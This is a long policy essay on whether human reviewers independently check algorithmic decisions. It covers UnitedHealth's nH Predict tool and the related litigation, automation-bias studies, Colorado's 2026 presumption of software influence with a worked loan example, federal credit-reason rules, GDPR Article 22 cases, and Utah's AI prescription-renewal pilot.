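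### Targets for the length of a stay

UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Former care coordinators, the nurses and therapists who follow each patient's progress, told Ross and Herman that the estimate then changed from a guide into a date they were expected to meet. According to internal documents, the coordinators' target in 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated, and in 2023 the target fell to less than 1%.

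The company calculated the percentage across all of a coordinator's patients. Ten patients with 100 estimated days between them could stay for 101 days in total. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed another week, the other nine would have to leave a combined six days early. The 2023 figure included short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital, which gave coordinators some room to let other patients stay longer.

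Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for filing documents late and missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. The company replied that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and never applied to an individual patient's care. *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, from KFF Health News, had quoted a naviHealth spokesman as saying that the predictions "are estimates only". That is hard to reconcile with a 1% margin, because a company that regards its predictions as rough guides has little reason to measure so precisely how far its staff depart from them.

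A training document told coordinators how to respond if a nurse objected that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the projection came from comparable patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" This makes the estimate a presumption that the nursing home must rebut. naviHealth said the purpose was to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. Both descriptions may be correct, since a presumption draws out evidence from anyone who has the time and records to answer it.

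Some coordinators did notice errors. In 2021, staff in at least two states reported that they had marked patients as not ready to leave, in some cases because the patients still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. The company's doctors ended payment anyway. A supervisor explained that one of these doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it didn't know of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read the whole file.

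Ross and Herman relied on internal documents and a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. The documents are good evidence that the targets existed. It is much less certain how often a target led to a wrong denial, because unhappy former staff aren't a representative sample and nobody has published a review of the files.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says that its doctors make every decision to deny care, without relying on the nH Predict tool. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief in a class action over the tool, about 2,000 coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these directors are licensed doctors who have eight to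 twelve weeks of training in the job and apply Medicare's criteria to the patient's own records.

On this account, the estimate is for planning. It helps coordinators arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves. They also use it to help decide when to review whether she still qualifies, though they can choose other dates.

Walter's case shows that a medical director at naviHealth once used the estimate as a reason for a denial. It doesn't refute UnitedHealth's description of its own plans, because Walter had a different insurer and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

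But suppose that no doctor at UnitedHealth ever looks at an estimate. The tool could still affect who loses payment, because it influences when and how often someone asks the question. Let *e* be the chance that a single review wrongly ends payment for a patient who qualifies. If reviews are independent, the chance of at least one wrong denial in *k* reviews is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ.

With *e* at 5%, the risk is 5% for one review and about 23% for five, because the patient has to win every time. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had two denials reversed on appeal in July 2022. A third denial came a few days after the second reversal, and this time he lost. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis.

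Insurers have a legitimate reason to check. For decades some nursing homes kept patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid for it, and most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. Several former naviHealth staff thought the tool was useful for understanding what a patient needed, but objected to how managers applied it.

### Who had to prove what, and what an appeal costs

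In practice the burden moved several times between the nursing home bed and the courtroom:

| Stage | Who had to show what | Result if they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Review during the stay | The nursing home, that the patient still needed daily skilled care | A doctor could end payment |
| Appeal to an outside review organisation | The patient, that the denial was wrong | Payment stayed stopped |
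| Hearing before a judge, in the Walter and Millam cases | The insurer, that it had a good reason | The insurer had to pay |
| Class action | The patients, that UnitedHealth broke a written promise | The patients lose |

Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealth customer in Wisconsin, went through the first three of these stages. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The estimate was 15 days. Shortly after the 15 days were up, at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon, her family learned that payment had ended, though staff were still moving her with a hoist. Her daughter, Holly Hennessy, made about 100 telephone calls to find out why and where her mother could go.

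Millam lost her first two appeals. The outside organisation found no medical issue that called for daily skilled nursing. She stayed in the home anyway, for nearly three months in all, and the bill came to almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason to deny care to someone who was still "a safety risk", and that it should pay in full. The official record shows no contribution from UnitedHealth to the hearing. The facts about her condition in August were the same in each appeal, so the result probably changed partly because the judge asked what the insurer's reason was.

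A patient can get this far only if she can pay or borrow in the meantime. If further care costs $15,000 and she has an 80% chance of winning, the appeal recovers $12,000 on average, but she has to find the whole $15,000 first. If she can't, she goes home, and she won't get back the weeks of treatment she missed even if she later wins. Chris Comfort, who helps run a hospital for dying patients in New York, told Ross and Herman that appeals can last two and a half years for people with three months to live.

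The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) treats this timing as legally important. Patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the patients in this class action had. Judge John Tunheim excused them, partly because payment stops during the appeal and a later refund can't repair the injury. In an earlier case where benefits continued during the appeal, the court had found no such harm. He also relied on allegations that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins and pays the few claims that come near the final level, so that no case reaches a court. He had to accept these allegations as true at that stage.

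The patients further allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and that UnitedHealth therefore knew the tool was inaccurate. This inference is weaker than it looks because the reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed. If an insurer issued 1,000 denials and patients appealed 10 and won 9, the appeals would prove 9 denials wrong and leave 990 unexamined. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the overall error rate lower than 90%. But many people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, so nobody can assume the unappealed denials were correct. To find the error rate, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of all denials.

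### A lawsuit about a promise

The families of two patients who had died filed the class action in November 2023. Tunheim dismissed five of its seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. A court can apply ordinary contract law to decide whether the company kept that promise.

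The patients have to prove that software took the place of the staff and doctors UnitedHealth promised, so the case will not settle whether any denial was medically justified. UnitedHealth may have kept its promise if a doctor read the file carefully and reached a terrible decision, and may have broken it if the software decided, even where the decision was right.

UnitedHealth holds nearly all the evidence on this point. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to produce much of it, including documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors involved, and documents from its internal AI review board. It may withhold the source code,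 the underlying data and the medical guidelines on which the tool is based. The patients won at least part of what they requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to examine the records, but it doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time. A higher denial rate could also, in principle, mean that UnitedHealth had previously paid for too much care.

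No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage, or whether the case can proceed on behalf of all the affected customers. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the patients to request class status and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

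At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. One of the patients' theories of loss, set out in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that every customer overpaid for a plan that promised human review and did not deliver it. Under this theory, thousands of people would not each have to prove what treatment they should have received. If the defence succeeds, the patients could lose this way of measuring their loss.

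### When a signature counts as evidence

A doctor's signature is evidence that a denial is justified only if the doctor is more likely to sign a correct denial than a wrong one. Suppose a group of doctors reviews 1,000 proposed denials, of which 200 are wrong. If they sign 98% of the correct denials and 90% of the wrong ones, they approve 784 correct denials and 180 wrong ones. About 19% of the signed denials are wrong, compared with 20% before the review. More careful doctors might sign 95% of the correct denials and 30% of the wrong ones, approving 760 and 60, which would reduce the share of errors to about 7%, but the paperwork would look the same.

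An operator can test whether its doctors catch wrong denials by planting some it knows to be wrong and counting how many they stop. If the doctors stop all of 100 planted errors, the rule of three puts their miss rate at no more than about 3%, with 95% confidence. Researchers have run similar experiments on clinicians, using diagnoses rather than insurance denials, to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

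The best-known study is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably good AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some participants also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was too small to rule out chance.

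Training may not solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Each worked through six cases with a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the three with errors was about twice as large. The trial was small, but these doctors were better prepared than most reviewers are likely to be.

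Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

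Another way to make a reviewer more independent is to ask for their judgment before showing them the machine's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore protects against bad advice but also leads reviewers to reject some good advice. That trade-off may be acceptable for insurance denials, since wrongly ending care usually does more harm than funding a few extra days.

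None of these clinicians had a manager comparing their answers with the machine's. An insurance reviewer with a target for matching the machine has another reason to agree with it, so the experiments may understate the problem. But a medical director can read a complete file and telephone the nursing home, which a participant in an experiment can't. The coordinators who objected to ending antibiotic treatment had dealt with the patients' nursing homes and could point to a clear Medicare rule. They caught the errors but had no authority to stop the denials.

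Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's examples, which include the Air France 447 disaster, blaming the human operator protects the technology's reputation. A doctor who signs hundreds of denials can protect an insurer in the same way. If a denial proves wrong, the insurer can attribute the error to the doctor and still describe the tool as a planning aid. A user who clicks through a software agent's approval prompts is in a similar position.

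### Rules that require an approver

California's *Physicians Make Decisions Act* (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. This person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The insurer may not use a tool that bases its decision solely on group data, such as ending payment on day 17 because similar patients had left by then. State regulators can inspect the software.

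The Act puts the duty on the insurer, but a patient who suspects that the doctor barely glanced at her file still has to get someone to investigate. The Act creates no presumption in her favour, whereas Colorado's 2026 rules make the operator prove that a review was independent. The Act probably doesn't help people like Walter and Millam, even in California, because if federal law displaces state rules on how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions, as Tunheim held, it most likely displaces the Act too.

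Those patients depend on Medicare's own rules. A federal court held in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment and that insurers' general rules of thumb can't replace it. Since 2024, Medicare has explicitly applied this principle to algorithms. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" care. It said a qualified clinician must reassess the patient before care ends.

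The word "alone" weakens the rule. The medical director in Walter's case cited the prediction but also asserted that Walter had recovered, which might have technically satisfied the rule. A stronger version would require the doctor to record which facts about the patient showed that she was ready to leave. An appeal could then start from the insurer's evidence, and a denial without that record would fail immediately.

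Medicare is also testing advance approval in its traditional programme, where it has rarely required it. The trial, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. It covers a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Technology companies screen the requests with AI, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The provider must produce the evidence, either before the treatment or before payment, and can resubmit a refused request. Settling a dispute before an operation is better for patients than stopping payment halfway through a stay, because nobody is left with a $40,000 bill, although delay can also cause harm.

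However, Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save, so they earn more when their clinicians deny coverage. That gives them much the same incentive as a company that sets targets for the length of a stay. Medicare has said it will audit their decisions and adjust their payments for quality, and those audits will have to be good to counter that incentive.

The European Union's AI Act requires two approvers in one situation, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Under Article 14(5), the operator may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An amending law delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and for this category they now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026).

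A second reviewer helps more if the two people judge the match separately, as the Act requires. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 9%. If the same high score misleads them both, they could both miss as many as 30%, in which case the second signature adds nothing. Showing the reviewers the two photographs without the score would probably help more than adding a third reviewer. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so the requirement may not prevent a wrongful arrest like that of Robert Williams in Detroit.

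## Colorado's 2026 rules: a score that was seen is presumed to have counted

A customer who suspects that a reviewer merely copied a computer's answer can rarely prove it, because the company holds the records of how the reviewer worked. To address this problem, Colorado's Department of Law, headed by the Attorney General, would presume that a software score influenced a decision if the person deciding saw the score and the decision agreed with it. The company would then have to produce evidence that it didn't.

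The Department proposed the presumption in August 2026, kept it in an interim draft in October, and adopted its rules in November. The rules implement the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination that never came into force. According to an opinion piece, Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026), the new law requires companies to explain how their models decided, whereas the old one required them to keep those models from discriminating.

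### Which decisions the law covers

Under the Act, a "consequential decision" is one about a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. A price or contract term also counts if it is likely to prevent someone from getting access. The Act applies when software "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that its output is more than a de minimis factor (one too small to matter legally) and affects the outcome, for example by scoring people, ranking them or narrowing the options.

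Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a decision outside the Act. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, argues that an output will usually be more than a de minimis factor, since otherwise a company would have no reason to use the tool. That argument may be too broad, because a company can use a tool for planning, as UnitedHealth says it does with nH Predict.

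The Act has many exemptions, including calculators, databases, advertising, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and controls on money laundering. Most hospitals and health insurers are also exempt from the main duties because federal health privacy law covers them, except when they make employment decisions or use software to decide who gets help with medical bills. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant. The main duties would therefore probably not apply to a tool such as nH Predict, even though the Act lists health care and insurance among the areas it covers.

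The Act also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, even though leaving something out of a summary can determine the outcome of a case. If a language model condenses a 40-page loan file to one page and omits the letter explaining a missed payment, the loan officer may refuse the loan without ever seeing a score. Under the August proposal, a statement in the summary that the applicant is unreliable would count as an inference, which the Act can cover, but the omission of her letter might not.

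### What triggers the presumption and what rebuts it

The Act doesn't say who has to prove material influence, but it lets the Attorney General write presumptions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, set three conditions:

- The output is a score, ranking, recommendation, prediction or other inference about the person, or it sets a threshold or limits the options.
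- The decision-maker reviews the output before or while deciding, or someone uses it to screen the data that the decision-maker sees.
- The decision is consistent with the output.

The Department asked the public to choose between two standards for rebutting it:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is de minimis | Its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
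| If other evidence mattered more | Not enough on its own | May be enough |
| Evidence that helps the company | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off consistently | The decision-maker analysed substantial other evidence that supported the result, and had the authority and expertise to decide |

Standard 1 mainly tests whether the output could have affected the decision-maker's thinking at all. Standard 2 allows the output to have had some effect, provided that a proper analysis outweighed it.

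According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft applied the presumption to a tool that scores employees for promotion, even if the manager also interviews them all and reads their files. The employer could rebut the presumption only with evidence of how the manager reached the decision.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes three ways an AI output can materially influence a decision under the adopted rules: the decision-maker reviews it, someone uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or the company uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The August presumption had no equivalent of the third. Read literally, it didn't cover a fully automatic refusal, where no decision-maker reviews anything, although the Act plainly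 does.

The August wording allows evidence to rebut the presumption but doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. Under Colorado's rule of evidence for civil cases, as under federal Rule 301, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the burden of producing evidence. If a court applied that rule here, credible evidence of independent judgment from the company would cancel the presumption, and the Attorney General would then have to prove that the score counted.

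### One loan refusal, with two different records

A woman in Denver applies for a personal loan of $12,000. The lender's software gives her a risk score of 71 out of 100, where higher is worse, and recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the score and refuses the loan, so all three conditions in the August proposal are met.

In the first version, the officer opened the score before anything else, spent 90 seconds on the file and wrote "score too high". He had authority to approve the loan but no training in reading bank statements. He had agreed with the software in 398 of his last 400 files. The lender's rebuttal fails under either standard, because the officer formed no judgment before seeing the score and did no other analysis that could have outweighed it.

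In the second version, the lender hides the score until the underwriter has entered a provisional decision. An experienced underwriter spends 25 minutes on the applicant's payslips and bank statements and finds that debt payments would take 52% of the applicant's income, above the written limit of 45% that the lender applies to everyone. The underwriter enters a refusal, sees the score and confirms her decision. Over the past year she has disagreed with the software in 60 of 400 files.

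The presumption still arises because she saw the score before making the decision final, but the lender can now rebut it. Under Standard 1, the lender can show that her judgment came first and that a documented limit determined the outcome. Under Standard 2, it can point to her analysis, authority and expertise.

Neither standard mentions the time an officer spent or how often she has disagreed with the tool. Both facts could still help under Standard 1, which accepts any other persuasive evidence of independent judgment. If the officer and the software are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

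0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

They should therefore disagree in about 72 of 400 files. The underwriter's 60 disagreements are close to that, but the first officer's two are far fewer. This doesn't prove that he copied the software, because independent assessments agree much more often when most applications are easy or when the same misleading document leads both to the same error.

If the lender has no written debt limit and the underwriter sees the score before she does her 25 minutes of work, the lender would probably succeed under Standard 2 but fail under Standard 1, where a factor isn't trivial just because others weighed more. The experiments on automation bias support Standard 1 here, since they found that even experienced clinicians shift their judgments towards a wrong suggestion they have seen.

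### What follows when the law applies

The presumption determines whether the Act applies to the refusal, not whether the refusal was right. The first officer may have turned down someone who could never have repaid the loan. The underwriter may have counted the same debt twice, and the applicant would then have no right under the Act to make the lender reconsider.

Most of the lender's duties begin after the decision. Beforehand, it only has to give notice that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent link or public posting. After refusing an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision, explain the software's role in it and tell her how to find out more. She can ask the lender to correct inaccurate data, but the Act doesn't require it to correct a score or a prediction. She can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have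 training and the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The adopted rules specify when a company may decline such a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

Meanwhile the applicant has no loan. The October draft would have required companies to suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. That would have helped someone whose benefits an agency had cut, because the payments could have continued, but suspending a refusal would not have given the loan applicant the $12,000.

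The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required the company to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, not merely cite its internal standards. If a risk score was a principal reason, the company had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. A company that couldn't accurately explain why the software had influenced the decision would be in breach, though the adverse decision would still stand. Under Robodebt, a missing explanation counted against the welfare recipient instead.

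### Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. That provision expires in 2030. The Act gives individuals no new right to sue, but it preserves existing claims, such as those for discrimination.

The legislature gave the Department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. The Attorney General can use other staff, but because the funding is so small, a presumption that lets him skip some investigation is especially useful. The presumption doesn't help an applicant whose complaint nobody pursues.

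The rules were not yet final in late November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The Department had adopted them and asked the Attorney General for a formal opinion. The next step was to file the rules and the opinion with the Secretary of State. The rules become final 20 days after publication, so they would have to be published by 12 December to be final on 1 January.

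A lawsuit by xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, could delay enforcement further. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier law. Under a court order that Moore & Van Allen describe, the company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the new Act. The Attorney General can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. xAI may not make the request, but if it does, the Act could take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it.

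### Industry's objections

Technology companies think the Act's threshold is too low. CCIA (2026), a trade association, contrasts it with California's rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), a human counts as involved under those rules if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A lender with such a reviewer could therefore avoid California's rules even if the score strongly influenced the decision. Colorado's lower threshold covers such decisions, but companies will have to send many more notices, some about scores that made little difference.

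A better objection is that agreement with the software is weak evidence of influence. At the public hearing on 26 October, some speakers argued that an output shouldn't count as evidence of influence when an independent review reached the same result, according to the Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The earlier figures support this objection. An officer who copies the software always agrees with it, and an officer who decides independently agrees 82% of the time. If both kinds of officer are equally common, a single agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.82), or about 55%.

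The case for the presumption is instead that the lender holds the evidence. The lender can easily record when the officer opened the score and when she entered her decision, and the applicant can see neither. The Schaffers made a similar argument in the US Supreme Court and lost, because Congress had already given parents ways to get the school's information. A loan applicant has no comparable way to see how an officer worked.

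The third complaint is about cost. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the Department published no quantitative cost estimate for the rules. The Department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply. Small businesses are not exempt, and companies must keep records for three years. Under either of the August standards, they might also have to preserve evidence of independent judgment, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

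Lenders can avoid some of this cost. If a small lender refuses 2,000 applicants a year and spends five extra minutes documenting each independent judgment, the extra work takes about 167 hours a year. A lender that finds this too expensive can accept that the Act applies and send the notices, most of which software can produce, though it would still have to pay for corrections and human reviews. The complaint about the missing estimate is fair, since without one nobody can tell whether the rules are worth their cost.

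The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* also asked for objective signs of human involvement, such as authority to review relevant information and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. Authority alone is a weak sign, because the officer who spent 90 seconds on the file had that authority and almost never used it. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, pressed the Department for stronger rules.

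### Reasons for refusing credit

The applicant in Denver has a right to reasons even if the lender rebuts the presumption. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. This duty applies whether a person or a computer decided, so nobody has to establish how much the score counted. Colorado's 2026 Act treats the federal duty as current law and accepts a single notice under both laws if the notice also contains the information Colorado requires.

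Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Its official commentary describes a method that finds the reasons for a low score by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose she scored 10 points for income against an average of 14, 5 for length of employment against 15, and 20 for payment history against 21. The shortfalls are 4, 10 and 1, so the main reasons are length of employment and income. This method works well when the score is a simple sum. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on the others, and different methods of explaining the score can produce different reasons.

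In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. That duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew its advice.

The lender must state its true reasons, such as "length of employment," but it doesn't have to prove that they were good or explain how a factor counted against the applicant. If she thinks the refusal was discriminatory, she has to prove it. She can sue the lender herself for failing to give reasons, which Colorado's Act doesn't allow.

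### Article 22 after SCHUFA and Uber

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If no exception applies, the decision is unlawful, whereas under Colorado's Act it would stand.

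Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having someone click a button. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied information about her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only produced scores and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could avoid Article 22 because it didn't make the lending decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

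"Draws strongly" is a higher threshold than Colorado's "more than de minimis", and no presumption helps the applicant meet it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases, but an individual would struggle to gather the evidence for such a finding.

A case against Uber tested human review more directly. Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that a specialist team had made the decisions. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. The appeal court asked, among other things, what qualified the reviewers to decide. The Regulation supports placing this burden on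 Uber because it requires companies to demonstrate that they comply. Colorado's presumption would put a similar burden on the company from the start.

### Licensing a system before anyone uses it

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose placing the burden earlier still, by requiring developers to obtain a licence before anyone uses a high-risk system. The developer would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. Without that evidence, the lender in Denver could not use the system to score applicants. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that remedies after the event have failed because foreseeable harms reach vulnerable people who have little or no recourse, which is also what happened in Robodebt.

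A licence would require far more from the regulator than Colorado's Act does. An agency with 0.4 of an extra employee could not examine every scoring model in the state. Slow reviews would also harm people, such as applicants whom a careless officer refuses but a good model would approve. Large developers could afford the application more easily than small ones.

The developer would also have to prove that its system doesn't discriminate. No test can establish this completely, so the agency would have to decide what error rate is acceptable and for which groups. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3,000 independent cases without a serious error to show that fewer than one applicant in 1,000 suffers one. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the developer needs about 150,000 applications to get 3,000 from that group.

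Even then, a licence justifies only the system as a whole. A licensed model could still refuse the woman in Denver because the lender's file didn't include her new job, so she would need a way to see the data and correct it.

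## Prescription renewals in Utah: human review first, then none

Utah is trying a less burdensome way than a full licence to make a developer prove its case. It allows Doctronic, a start-up in New York, to renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot while a doctor approves each renewal, and plans to withdraw the doctors in stages if the results are good. The service went live around the start of 2026. In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). By December there was no public sign that the system had begun to renew prescriptions for any class of drug without a doctor's approval.

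The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the pilot's terms. Although it is titled a draft, Doctronic and two state agencies signed it in October 2025. The agreement was to last twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more. The pilot has therefore depended on an extension since late October 2026, and it isn't clear whether the state has formally granted one.

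### What the state waived

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's AI office can suspend state rules for a particular AI product for a limited time, but only with the consent of the agency that regulates the field, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which agreed not to enforce:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's system authorises a renewal
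- some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient
- the rules on professional conduct, against a doctor who is merely the named prescriber on a renewal and had no contact with the patient.

Because of the last waiver, a doctor's name on a renewal will not show that a doctor considered the case once advance review ends.

All other laws still apply, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. It doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous, so in principle Doctronic has to keep the state satisfied throughout.

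The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The AI office adds in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, that the list leaves out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes the diabetes drug metformin and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. In the same memorandum, the office mentions that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and proposes a compulsory blood test for patients on chlorthalidone.

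### What the system checks

A renewal goes through five steps:

1. An outside company confirms the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had.
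5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

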